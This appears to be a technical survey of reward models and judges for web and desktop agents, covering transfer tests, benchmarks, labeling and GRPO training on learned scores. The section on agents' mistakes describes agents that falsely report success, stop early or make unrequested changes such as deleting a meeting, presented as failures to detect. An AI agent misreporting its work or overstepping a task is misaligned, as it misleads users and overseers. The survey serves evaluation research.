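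*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) solves the labeling problem with a checker. It trains a process reward for maths and coding on expert solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, counts only the learner's wrong answers as negatives, and adds the learner's correct answers to the expert's. They report that this made training more stable and improved the final results. With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 41.6% in maths and 39.8% in coding, compared with 38.4% and 35.5% for reinforcement learning rewarded only on outcomes. The algorithm uses the outcome of every attempt to sort the data, and the main experiments also add the outcome to the policy's reward, although the paper describes the method as learning from expert trajectories only.

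Both RARO and rePIRL train models that give a single answer, and Wu and colleagues leave agentic tasks to future work. Methods from 2026 that retrain the reward model this way for multi-turn agents are hard to find. To try this without a checker, a developer could have people judge a sample of the learner's highest-scoring attempts in each round, add the successes to the expert demonstrations, and keep the rest as negatives. People would then be judging the attempts where a wrong label does the most harm, and their judgments would also give a rough estimate, each round, of how often a high score is a false positive.

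## Testing on websites, applications and tasks not seen in training

Retraining keeps a reward model up to date with one agent on one set of tasks, but users will give the agent other tasks, often on websites and in applications missing from the training data. To estimate how accurate the reward model's scores will be on those tasks, developers set aside part of their data before training and test the model on it.

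### What each held-out split can show

Suppose the training demonstrations come from a few dozen websites, including one online calendar. Developers can then hold out four kinds of novelty:

| What is new | Example | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Setting a weekly reminder in the same calendar | The reward model compares the trajectory with the instruction and doesn't just recognise tasks from training |
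| Site | Moving a meeting in another company's calendar | It doesn't depend on one site's layout |
| Domain | Booking a flight | It can judge conditions, such as a limit on the fare, that its training tasks never contained |
| Platform | Changing a setting in a phone app | It can interpret different screens and actions, such as swipes |

A new domain nearly always includes new sites and new tasks, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which change caused it. The held-out tasks may also be easier or harder than the others. One way to correct for this is to run an untrained judge on every split and see whether the trained model's lead shrinks as the tasks become less familiar. Another is to train a second reward model on the test sites too and compare the two models.

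The number of held-out sites matters as well as the number of tasks, because a scorer that misreads one page of a site will probably misread others. If there are $n$ test tasks with $m$ on each site, and the scorer's errors within a site have correlation $\rho$, the test is about as informative as one with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. With 200 tasks on ten sites and $\rho = 0.2$, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 42. For a scorer that is right 80% of the time, the standard error rises from 2.8 points to 6.2.

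### How Web-Shepherd scores a step

Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd on expert demonstrations and tested it on all of these splits except the one with a new platform. Their annotators wrote and carried out 851 tasks on 50 websites, and reviewers discarded 15% of the data. The annotators also wrote a checker for each task, but they revised the checker when it rejected the demonstration, so the evidence that the demonstrations succeeded is still human judgment.

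At each step, several models proposed alternatives to the expert's action. Rules then removed proposals that might also have been right. For example, an agent can click a search box before typing or type into it directly, so neither action counts as an error when the expert did the other. Clicking an unrelated element does count as an error. The filtering left 30,960 rejected actions for 9,473 expert ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can't catch every valid alternative.

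GPT-4o wrote a checklist from each instruction and demonstration, usually with three to five subgoals. The subgoals are deliberately broad. For example, applying two filters counts as one subgoal, so the agent can apply them in either order. Web-Shepherd learned to write a checklist for a new instruction and to judge a proposed action against it.

For each of the $L$ items on the checklist, the model answers "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score for action $a$ after observation $o$ is

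$$r(o,a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\Big]$$

averaged over five sampled answers. Suppose the calendar task has three items: open the budget review, set the new date and time, and invite Dana. The review is already open, so the first item contributes 1. If the agent now picks Thursday, the model might give the second item a 10% chance of "Yes" and an 80% chance of "In Progress", which contributes 0.5. The score is $(1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5$. If the agent picks Friday and the model gives "In Progress" only a 20% chance, the score is $(1 + 0.1 + 0)/3 \approx 0.37$.

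Using the probabilities, the 8-billion-parameter model ranked every step correctly in 63.7% of tasks on the benchmark described below, averaged over four test sets. When Kim and colleagues used a single written answer instead, the figure was only 14.8%. Written answers probably tie too often to separate five candidate actions.

A checklist can also undervalue necessary actions that complete no item. One of Web-Shepherd's common errors was giving a low score to scrolling that would have revealed what the agent needed.

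### Results on Mind2Web and WebArena

To test the scores, Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench, which has 776 steps from 220 tasks. Each step has one expert action and four rejected actions, which they checked by rule and by hand. Step accuracy is the share of steps where the expert's action gets the highest score. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks where this happens at every step.

Three of the test sets come from Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations on real websites, and the fourth comes from WebArena. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

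| Test set | Tasks | Step accuracy | Trajectory accuracy | Trajectory accuracy with its own checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 40 | 82.4% | 57.5% | 50.0% |
| Cross-website | 39 | 80.4% | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Cross-domain | 121 | 85.9% | 61.2% | 43.8% |
| WebArena | 20 | 95.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |

Trajectory accuracy is a strict measure because a single wrong step makes the whole task count as wrong. On WebArena, the model made three errors in 69 steps, each in a different task, so its trajectory accuracy was 17 out of 20. Random guessing would get every step right in a typical task of three or four steps less than 1% of the time. Trajectory accuracy also depends heavily on task length. If errors were independent, the cross-domain step accuracy of 86% would give a trajectory accuracy of about 59% for tasks of typical length but only 5% for tasks of 20 steps.

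The test is lenient in other ways. Every step follows a history of correct actions, so the test doesn't cover steps taken after an agent has made a mistake. The benchmark also contains no complete failed attempts. An accuracy of 85% therefore doesn't mean the model can tell successful attempts from failed ones 85% of the time.

The samples are small. A result of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%, and the differences between the three Mind2Web sets could be noise. Comparing Web-Shepherd with GPT-4o roughly corrects for differences in difficulty between the sets. With the same checklists and no training, GPT-4o's step accuracy was 46.5%, 52.0%, 51.3% and 53.6% on the four sets, in the order of the table. Web-Shepherd led by 36, 28, 35 and 42 points, and its lead showed no sign of shrinking as the tasks became less familiar.

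However, these results use the benchmark's reference checklists, and a user's new request doesn't come with one. When Web-Shepherd wrote its own checklists, trajectory accuracy fell by 7.5 points on the cross-task set and 17.4 points on the cross-domain set. Kim and colleagues found checklists that relied on filters the site didn't have, an error that seems more likely on an unfamiliar kind of site. The last column is a better guide to what a developer should expect on new tasks.

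### Which of the test sites were new?

Mind2Web's test splits are named for how they differ from its own training set. The cross-task split has new tasks on websites from the training set, the cross-website split has new websites in domains from the training set, and the cross-domain split has new domains. Web-Shepherd was trained on different demonstrations, so these names are accurate for it only if its 50 training websites come from Mind2Web's training set.

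Every site in the cross-website and cross-domain sets is probably new to Web-Shepherd. According to the paper's appendix, the 50 sites used to train Web-Shepherd came from Mind2Web's training set, but the main text mentions only the pool of sites used in Mind2Web. There seems to be no published site-by-site comparison.

The cross-task set is harder to classify because Kim and colleagues dropped sites that blocked automated browsing, so some cross-task sites may be missing from the 50. If so, the set mixes known and new sites, and its similar score to the other two sets is weaker evidence that accuracy drops little on new sites.

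Web-Shepherd hadn't seen WebArena's sites, although a shop or forum among them may resemble sites it had.

### Choosing actions on WebArena-lite

Kim and colleagues also used Web-Shepherd to guide agents on WebArena-lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks with corrected checkers. At each step they sampled 20 responses from the agent, took the five most frequent actions as candidates, and executed the one Web-Shepherd scored highest.

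| Agent | No search | GPT-4o-mini as judge, with checklists | Web-Shepherd 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.6% | 24.2% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

This is stronger evidence than the benchmark scores, because the agents acted on the sites and programs checked the results. Web-Shepherd helped GPT-4o-mini complete 18 more tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain of 13 tasks for GPT-4o is less certain.

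But WebArena-lite has only five sites, and 13 of GPT-4o-mini's 18 extra successes came from two of them, a shop's administration pages and a map. GPT-4o's successes on GitLab fell from 18 tasks to 15, so a developer can't assume that an agent will improve on every new site.

### A retest by another group

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WebArbiter*, tested Web-Shepherd on a larger benchmark, WebPRMBench. It has 1,150 steps, each again with one correct action and four rejected ones. It adds steps from WebArena; AssistantBench, which has open-ended tasks on real websites; and WorkArena, which covers office work such as updating schedules in an IT system. They also presented a rival model, WebArbiter, which they trained on Web-Shepherd's data.

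WebArbiter compares two candidate actions at a time. It writes out criteria, such as whether an action makes progress towards the goal, then applies them to both candidates and picks one. It was trained first on 10,000 examples written by OpenAI's o3 model, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for picking the expert's action. The table gives the percentage of steps where each model picked the correct action over all four others. Random choice would average 20%.

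| Model | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 39.2 | 42.8 | 53.3 | 35.9 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | 35.8 | 33.6 | 37.9 |
| WebArbiter 7B without written criteria | 94.3 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| WebArbiter 7B | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 62.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 |

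On WorkArena, Web-Shepherd did little better than chance and worse than an untrained model of similar size. AssistantBench has only 30 steps, so its results are much less reliable.

Web-Shepherd got 73.7% of the Mind2Web steps in WebPRMBench right. This roughly agrees with its original test on WebRewardBench, where it got 84.0% right with reference checklists and 77.4% with its own. The two benchmarks have the same number of Mind2Web steps in each split, and they are probably the same steps.

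On WebArena, Web-Shepherd originally got 65 of 69 steps right with its own checklists, but only about 88 of 201 in the retest. If the 201 include the original 69 and the model did equally well on those, it got only 23 of the 132 new steps right, or 17%, which is slightly worse than guessing. A model that had learned anything useful about websites should do better, so the retest may also have differed in how it ran the model. Zhang and colleagues used Web-Shepherd's published figures for the search on WebArena-lite rather than rerunning it.

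The version of their own model without written criteria had the highest accuracy on Mind2Web, which includes new sites and new domains, but it scored 25 to 30 points below the full model everywhere else. So good results on every split of one dataset don't guarantee transfer to another.

The way Kim and colleagues added reasoning to the demonstrations may partly explain this. A language model wrote a reason for each expert action after seeing the screen that followed, while the rejected actions came from models that hadn't seen what would happen next, so a scorer could learn to recognise reasons written with hindsight. This shortcut would work on all four of WebRewardBench's test sets, because a model also added the reasons for their correct actions afterwards. The correct actions in WebPRMBench's new steps come from agents' successful attempts, and the shortcut would fail there if those actions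 kept the agents' own reasoning.

This shortcut would be consistent with the sharp drop outside Mind2Web. It can't fully explain Web-Shepherd's results, though, because Web-Shepherd still helped on WebArena-lite, where every candidate action came from the agent. Retesting both sets with the reasoning removed would show how much the shortcut matters.

Training methods also affect transfer. WebArbiter used the same demonstrations and rejected actions as Web-Shepherd and reached about 70% on each of the other three benchmarks. Much of that ability may come from o3, because the model already scored between 55.6% and 61.8% on these benchmarks after learning from o3's examples alone, without reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues likewise found that a version of Web-Shepherd trained with the pairwise loss did worse than the original, particularly on WebArena.

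### Transfer when the labels come from outcomes

Other evidence comes from scorers trained on attempts with known or estimated outcomes. It shows what can transfer, but not whether a scorer could learn it from demonstrations and constructed failures alone.

When Xia trained a policy on one environment, the policy improved there and got worse on the others. When Xia instead trained a reward model on one environment and used it to pick the best of five attempts, performance on the others mostly improved. Xia suggests that a policy learns to favour the exact words of the actions in its training data, while a reward model only has to predict a number.

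The comparison also favours the reward model because training a policy can damage abilities it already had. Selection leaves the original policy unchanged, so even random choices would do little harm.

For the main version of AgentRM, Xia ran tree searches in WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and labeled each state with the average final reward that the environment gave to attempts passing through it. Xia then tested AgentRM on six other environments. In the table, the untrained judge and AgentRM each choose among five attempts by the same agent, Llama-3-8B.

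| Test environment | One greedy attempt | Untrained 8B judge | AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (grid world) | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Tool queries | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| Tool operations | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 |

AgentRM beat the untrained judge by 8 to 12 points on the four games and puzzles, but by almost nothing on the two sets of tool tasks. AgentRM's choices on the planning puzzles were still worse than a single greedy attempt. Transfer was strongest where the new environment was most like the training environments, as with BabyAI, which Xia notes resembles ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. It was weakest on the tool tasks, which are the closest to office work.

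Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026), in *Best-of-Q*, tested transfer to a new website directly. They trained a small scorer on an agent's attempts at Skyscanner, Momondo and a cruise-booking site, then used it to choose the agent's actions on Google Flights. The agent's success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.7%. A scorer trained on Google Flights reached 48.3%, but its training apparently included the test tasks. Each figure has a margin of about 6 points, so the drop in success from moving to a new site could be anything from nothing to quite large. The scorer trained on the other sites also needed more training attempts. All four sites sell travel, so this tests transfer to a new site within a familiar domain.

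Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, used the most careful split. They predict from an unfinished attempt whether an agent has made an error that it won't correct. They held out each of five categories of website in turn, including e-commerce, health services and travel, and trained a predictor on the other four. Because the extra data from four categories could hide a drop in performance on unfamiliar websites, they cut the training set to the size available within the held-out category and averaged over five random draws.

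Training on other categories worked about as well as training on the category being tested. The AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, differed by 0.0005 on average.

But the predictor is a simple logistic regression on 49 measurements of the agent's behaviour, such as how often it repeats an action, gets stuck in a loop, or gives a different answer when asked again. These signs of trouble look much the same on a shopping site and a health site. None of them measures whether the product matches the request, so the predictor would probably miss the error if an agent smoothly bought the wrong item. The near-perfect transfer that Pan and colleagues found therefore applies to detecting that an agent is struggling, and may not apply to judging whether it met an instruction. In addition, the labels came from final outcomes and from a language model that located the first uncorrected error, not from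 demonstrations.

### Which kinds of transfer have evidence?

For models trained on demonstrations, the evidence is best for new tasks and new websites, and it concerns scores for single steps:

| What is new | Evidence from demonstrations | Evidence from other training data |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Web-Shepherd's cross-task result | ARMAP's gains on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, mostly for weak agents |
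| Site | Web-Shepherd's cross-website result and its search on WebArena-lite | Best-of-Q on Google Flights |
| Domain | Mixed: Web-Shepherd did well on Mind2Web but poorly on WorkArena, while WebArbiter did well on both with help from o3 | AgentRM on four games and puzzles; behavioural warning signs across categories of website |
| Platform | None in these studies | None in these studies |

Reward models have not been shown to transfer to a new platform. ExeVRM was tested on Ubuntu, Mac, Windows and Android, but its training data covered all four. A developer who trains a reward model on websites and deploys it on phones has little evidence that it will work there.

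The idea that outcome scores learned from demonstrations will transfer to new sites is also an assumption. Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter rank possible next actions, which is easier than deciding whether a finished attempt met every condition. ExeVRM does judge whole attempts, but its held-out test recordings could show applications that also appeared in training.

A direct test would be to hold out ten sites from training, have an agent attempt 20 tasks on each, and ask people to judge the results. At OSReward's labeling speed, this would take about 157 hours.

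## Testing on the mistakes agents actually make

Even on a website that appears in the training demonstrations, an agent can behave in ways that no demonstration shows. Agents repeat actions that aren't working, stop halfway, report success falsely and change things nobody asked them to change, which people recording demonstrations seldom do. In the calendar task, an agent might reopen the date picker a dozen times, move the budget review but never invite Dana, report an invitation that the calendar never sent, or delete another meeting to free the slot.

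Training doesn't determine how a reward model will score attempts unlike any in its training data. The best possible score is $\log p_+ - \log p_-$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the attempt's probabilities under the distributions of demonstrations and constructed failures. If neither contains any loops, both probabilities are zero for an attempt that loops, and the score is undefined. The model still returns a number, which depends on how it generalises from other trajectories. Developers can construct some of these failures for testing, for instance by cutting a successful attempt short. They also need to test on real attempts, because ExeVRM did better than a prompted judge on recordings but worse on agents' attempts.

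### Which mistakes last to the end of an attempt?

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* describes a study of failed attempts by 12 agents at OSWorld's desktop tasks. Experts found the action that caused each failure and sorted these actions into 11 types. They then restored the computer to a point shortly after the mistake and had agents take over. The table shows six of the types. A mistake can belong to more than one type.

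| Mistake | Cases | Agents recovered and finished |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the target of a click or drag | 105 | 35.2% |
| Taking an action that has no effect | 68 | 42.6% |
| Skipping a necessary step, such as saving | 67 | 28.6% |
| Working on the wrong file, cell or slide | 40 | 12.7% |
| Misunderstanding the task | 23 | 16.7% |
| Not noticing that the task is finished or impossible | 13 | 11.1% |

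Agents recovered from misplaced clicks almost three times as often as from working on the wrong file. An outcome reward model scores finished attempts, so the failures it scores will tend to come from mistakes that agents don't repair. An agent that edits the wrong spreadsheet can do everything else correctly, and its trajectory then looks much like a successful one.

### Building a test set

Testing a scorer on a single agent's attempts measures only how well it judges that agent's typical behavior. *CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used attempts by seven agents with OSWorld success rates from 25.9% to 50.8%. A developer should also include attempts by the policy that will be trained on the scores, since its mistakes matter most.

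The people who label the attempts need a written definition of success, because reasonable definitions differ. For OSReward, Sun and colleagues counted a correct answer as a failure if the agent hadn't obtained or verified it in the environment. Lin and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if it left behind harmful changes that someone would have to undo. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that was asked to compare two shops' delivery times for a car part but also put the part in the shopping cart. They nearly always count this kind of unrequested action as a failure.

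At least two people should label each attempt independently. Their percentage agreement can look high just because most attempts have the same outcome, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of attempts on which two labelers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Rosset and colleagues had at least two people label each of 106 web attempts. The labelers agreed on 84 of them, or 79%. They would have agreed on about 52% by chance, so kappa was 0.57. With labels this uncertain, a lead of two or three points is little evidence that one scorer is better than another.

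People also miss failures. After labelers had given their own verdicts, Rosset and colleagues showed them an automatic judge's verdicts and reasons. The labelers then changed about a sixth of their verdicts, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. In one case, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It applied the right filters and the labeler approved, but the agent had passed over a cheaper car in the results. A judge's reasons can also sway people towards its mistakes, so labelers should record their own verdicts before they see the judge's.

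The results should give both the false-positive rate, which is the share of failures that the scorer accepts, and the false-negative rate, which is the share of successes that it rejects. Accuracy combines the two kinds of error. In one test, Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in a prompted judge. Accuracy on 140 attempts rose only from 67% to 70%, but the judge went from too lenient to too strict, as its false-positive rate fell from 45% to 10% and its false-negative rate rose from 24% to 44%.

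### Agents on the web: AgentRewardBench

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 attempts by four language models at tasks from five web benchmarks. For each attempt, an expert recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it repeated itself. According to Rosset and colleagues, the experts agreed 89.3% of the time. The original study tested 12 prompted judges, and none exceeded 70% precision, meaning that at least 30% of the attempts each judge accepted were failures.

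Newer models have overtaken the ones those judges ran on. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results, some quoted from earlier papers. Recall is the share of successes that the scorer accepts.

| Scorer | Kind | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own checkers | Program | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | Prompted | 82.0% | 47.8% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | Prompted | 75.2% | 53.6% |
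| World State Model 7B | Trained | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| SeekJudge-9B | Trained | 74.2% | 79.2% |

The trained scorers identified many more of the successful attempts than the prompted judges did, but with somewhat lower precision. SeekJudge-9B first turns the trajectory into a text timeline, then queries one screenshot at a time until it can decide. Wan and colleagues chose this design because judges did worse when the input contained many other screenshots from the same attempt alongside the decisive one.

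The benchmark's labels may be too generous. Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 attempts that the benchmark's labelers had marked as successes, and the expert rejected eight. In one, the agent was supposed to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. If the expert would reject the same share of all the attempts marked as successes, a judge that applied the expert's standard perfectly would have a recall of only about 73% against the benchmark's labels. But with a sample of 30, the true share of rejections could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%.

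Many of the failures are also easy to recognise. In 707 of the attempts the agent ran out of steps, and the labelers marked 94% of these as failures. A scorer could classify about half of the benchmark correctly just by checking whether the agent ran out of steps. Results for the attempts that agents ended themselves would better measure how well a scorer detects agents that stop too early or falsely report success.

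### Agents on the desktop: CUARewardBench

Lin and colleagues selected 272 attempts at OSWorld tasks, 139 successes and 133 failures, in ten categories of desktop software. Although OSWorld has its own checkers, people labeled the attempts, along with 346 important steps that they marked as good or bad. Lin and colleagues left out tasks that every agent failed or nearly every agent solved. They also left out attempts of 25 steps or more, which excludes many of the failures in which an early mistake shows up much later.

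Six of the seven models tested were prompted judges. The other, the World State Model, was trained on 860 attempts by agents at 43 of OSWorld's Chrome tasks, labeled by GPT-4o. In the table, judges given the lenient prompt checked only whether the task was complete at the end, while those given the strict prompt also checked for redundant steps and the first error.

| Scorer | Kind | Precision | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
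|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, lenient prompt | Prompted | 76.8% | 29.3% | 7.2% |
| GLM-4.5V, strict prompt | Prompted | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, strict prompt | Prompted | 63.1% | 30.8% | 49.6% |
| World State Model 7B | Trained | 70.0% | 9.0% | 79.9% |

GLM-4.5V was the most accurate model and scored about the same with both prompts (82.0% and 80.1%). The prompt mostly affected which kind of error it made.

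The World State Model started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training made it accept fewer failures, but it also rejected four in five successes. The published figures for Chrome imply that it accepted 8 of 16 successes there and 20 of 123 in all other software. The Chrome tasks in the test are probably among the 43 it trained on, so even the Chrome result may be too high. Its recall on AgentRewardBench was 72%, which shows that a good result on websites is weak evidence of how well a model will do on desktop programs.

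Lin and colleagues also sorted 53 of GLM-4.5V's wrong verdicts by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35.8% | The judge saw that the agent had set the decimal separator correctly, then argued itself out of it |
| Misread screenshot | 30.2% | The agent struck through a line except for its last few characters, and the judge accepted it |
| Misread action | 17.0% | The agent clicked "OK", and the judge thought it hadn't |
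| Missing knowledge | 15.1% | The agent magnified the whole screen instead of enlarging the text, and the judge accepted it |
| Evidence not on screen | 1.9% | The agent compressed an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size |

When Lin and colleagues accepted a verdict only if three judge-and-prompt combinations agreed, precision rose to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the rejected attempts were real failures. But by calculation, about a third of the attempts received no verdict. They developed the method from results on the same 272 attempts, so it may do less well on new ones.

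Judging single steps was harder. GLM-4.5V's accuracy was 66.9% with the strict prompt and 67.9% with another, on a set where slightly more than half of the steps were good.

### Two judges on 500 attempts

In May 2026, *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* compared two prompted judges on attempts by one agent, Qwen3-VL-Plus, at 500 desktop tasks. ZeroGUI's judge takes a vote among several verdicts. WebJudge first lists what the task requires, then picks out the relevant screenshots, and finally decides from those and the list of actions. Experts then checked the verdicts.

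The paper gives only accuracy and F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If both judges saw the same 500 attempts, these two figures are enough to narrow down the errors:

| | ZeroGUI | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.6% | 90.0% |
| F1 | 66.5% | 77.3% |
| Failures accepted | 98 to 117 | 0 to 19 |
| Successes rejected | 0 to 19 | 31 to 50 |

The agent must have succeeded on 116 to 135 of the tasks, so about half of the attempts that ZeroGUI accepted were failures. A judge that rejected every attempt would have been right 73% to 77% of the time, roughly as often as ZeroGUI. WebJudge is a much better source of rewards, although it rejected more than a quarter of the successes.

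The comparison covers only one agent. The experts were also checking verdicts the judges had already given, which may have led them to overlook some errors.

### The newest scores, and harder attempts

Sun and colleagues published the broadest test, OSReward, in July 2026. It contains 1,019 attempts from the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, 57% of which failed. A subset of 284 attempts, OSReward-Hard, consists mostly of those on which the human labelers disagreed. The researchers tested 27 prompted judges and two scorers of their own, called OS-Shepherd, which they trained on a larger set of attempts labeled by judge models.

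| Scorer | Kind | False positives, all | False negatives, all | False positives, hard | False negatives, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompted | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted | 12.2% | 8.2% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompted | 19.7% | 2.5% | 54.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Prompted | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | Trained | 13.8% | 15.0% | 39.9% | 31.4% |

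Two-thirds of the prompted judges' errors were accepting an unfinished task, and this was the most common error for every judge. On the hard subset, Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time, the same as a judge that rejected everything. The judges caught planning mistakes more easily than misread screens or badly executed actions, probably because an agent's written reasoning reveals a bad plan but not a misplaced click. Running the same judge twice with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. These changes mostly cancel out in an average, but in training each verdict becomes the reward for one attempt.

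Wan and colleagues built another difficult set, CUAStepBench, with 278 attempts in 177 applications. They kept attempts on which their own system was unsure.

| Scorer | Kind | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | – | 80.3% | 84.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Prompted | 87.2% | 70.3% |
| SeekJudge-9B | Trained | 68.6% | 80.8% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | Trained | 74.2% | 63.4% |

People also labeled every step in this set. SeekJudge-9B found only a third of the wrong steps, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were wrong. Anyone reporting a result on SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* must cover all 278 attempts and publish the log of every model call, which makes it hard to leave out unfavourable cases.

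No reward model trained only on demonstrations and constructed failures seems to have been tested on any of these sets. The World State Model, OS-Shepherd and SeekJudge-9B all learned from other models' judgments of trajectories. Their results show that a small trained scorer can come fairly close to a large prompted judge, but not that demonstrations would be enough to train such a scorer.

### What to require before training on a score

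Sun and colleagues describe 90% accuracy as a common standard for a reward model used in training. Whether that is enough depends on how often the agent succeeds, as it did when filtering a stronger agent's trajectories. If the agent's success rate is $p$, and the scorer accepts a share $r$ of the successes and $f$ of the failures, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

With Opus 4.8's error rates on the full OSReward set, precision would be 89% for an agent that succeeds on half of its attempts. It would be 48% for an agent that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts, so more than half of the rewarded attempts would be failures.

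The rates also have to come from attempts that weren't used to build the scorer. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier, a prompted judge, accepted 1% of failures in the set they used to develop it and 8% in another set. It accepted a little over two-thirds of the successes in both. For the agent that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts, the verifier's precision would be 88% if it accepted 1% of failures and 49% if it accepted 8%.

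A developer can solve the formula for the highest acceptable false-positive rate. The table assumes a target precision of 90% and a scorer that accepts 80% of successes. The last column uses the rule that if there are no errors in $n$ cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$.

| Agent's success rate | Highest false-positive rate | Failures to test, if the scorer accepts none |
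|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | About 300 |
| 30% | 3.8% | About 80 |
| 50% | 8.9% | About 34 |

The test needs more failures if the scorer accepts even one or two of them, or if many of the attempts are at the same few tasks. The 90% target is a judgment call, but a developer should choose a target before seeing the results.

At a minimum, the test should use new attempts by the policy the developer plans to train, on tasks that are not in the scorer's training data, with two people judging each attempt independently. The test should include at least 30 examples each of loops, early stops, false reports of success and harmful side effects. Even if the scorer rejects all 30 examples of one kind, its false-positive rate on that kind could still be about 10%.

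The scorer should also do better on these attempts than two easier alternatives. One is to accept every attempt that the agent finished within its step limit. The other is to use a prompted judge, which a developer can set up in an afternoon.

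## Training an agent on the learned score

A developer whose scorer passes such a test can use the scorer to train the agent. Training demands more of the scorer than best-of-n selection does, because every score changes the agent, whereas selection depends only on which attempt scores highest.

### From scores to updates

Several of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. The agent makes $G$ attempts at the same task, with scores $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and each attempt receives an advantage:

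$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G) + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives the objective that training then maximises:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\delta, 1+\delta)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

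Here $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens the agent wrote in attempt $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by the old one. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the attempt, and a negative one lowers it. Clipping removes the incentive to change any token's probability by much more than a fraction $\delta$ in one update.

Suppose an agent tries eight times to move the budget review to Thursday at 3 pm and invite Dana, and succeeds once. A perfect scorer gives the successful attempt 1 and the others 0, so its advantage is +2.65 and theirs are −0.38. If the scorer instead gives 1 to an attempt that left Dana out and 0 to the rest, that failed attempt gets +2.65 and the successful one gets −0.38. All the tokens in an attempt share its advantage, so training then reinforces the whole failed attempt and discourages every correct step in the successful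 one.

Subtracting the mean is useful because it removes the offset $c(x)$ from the scores of a model trained on pairs. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier because it can give a meaningless difference in scores the same effect as the difference between failure and success. If all eight attempts fail, and seven score 0.10 while the eighth scores 0.11, the advantages are again about −0.38 and +2.65.

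Groups in which every attempt failed show most clearly why training is harder than selection. It doesn't matter which failure best-of-n selection picks. A perfect checker would also do no harm in training, because equal rewards give every attempt an advantage of zero. (*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the agent may still change slightly if the objective includes a penalty for drifting from an earlier policy.) But if a scorer accepts one of the failures, that attempt gets a positive advantage, and training pushes the agent to repeat it.

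### How many of the rewarded attempts succeeded?

Song and colleagues report no agents trained on ExeVRM's scores, but its published precision and recall can be used to estimate how often it would reward such an agent for a failed attempt. On their balanced test set, its precision was 82.9% and its recall 87.7%. Given 100 successes and 100 failures, it would accept 87.7 of the successes. Those would be 82.9% of everything it accepted, so it would also accept about 18 failures, a false-positive rate of about 18%.

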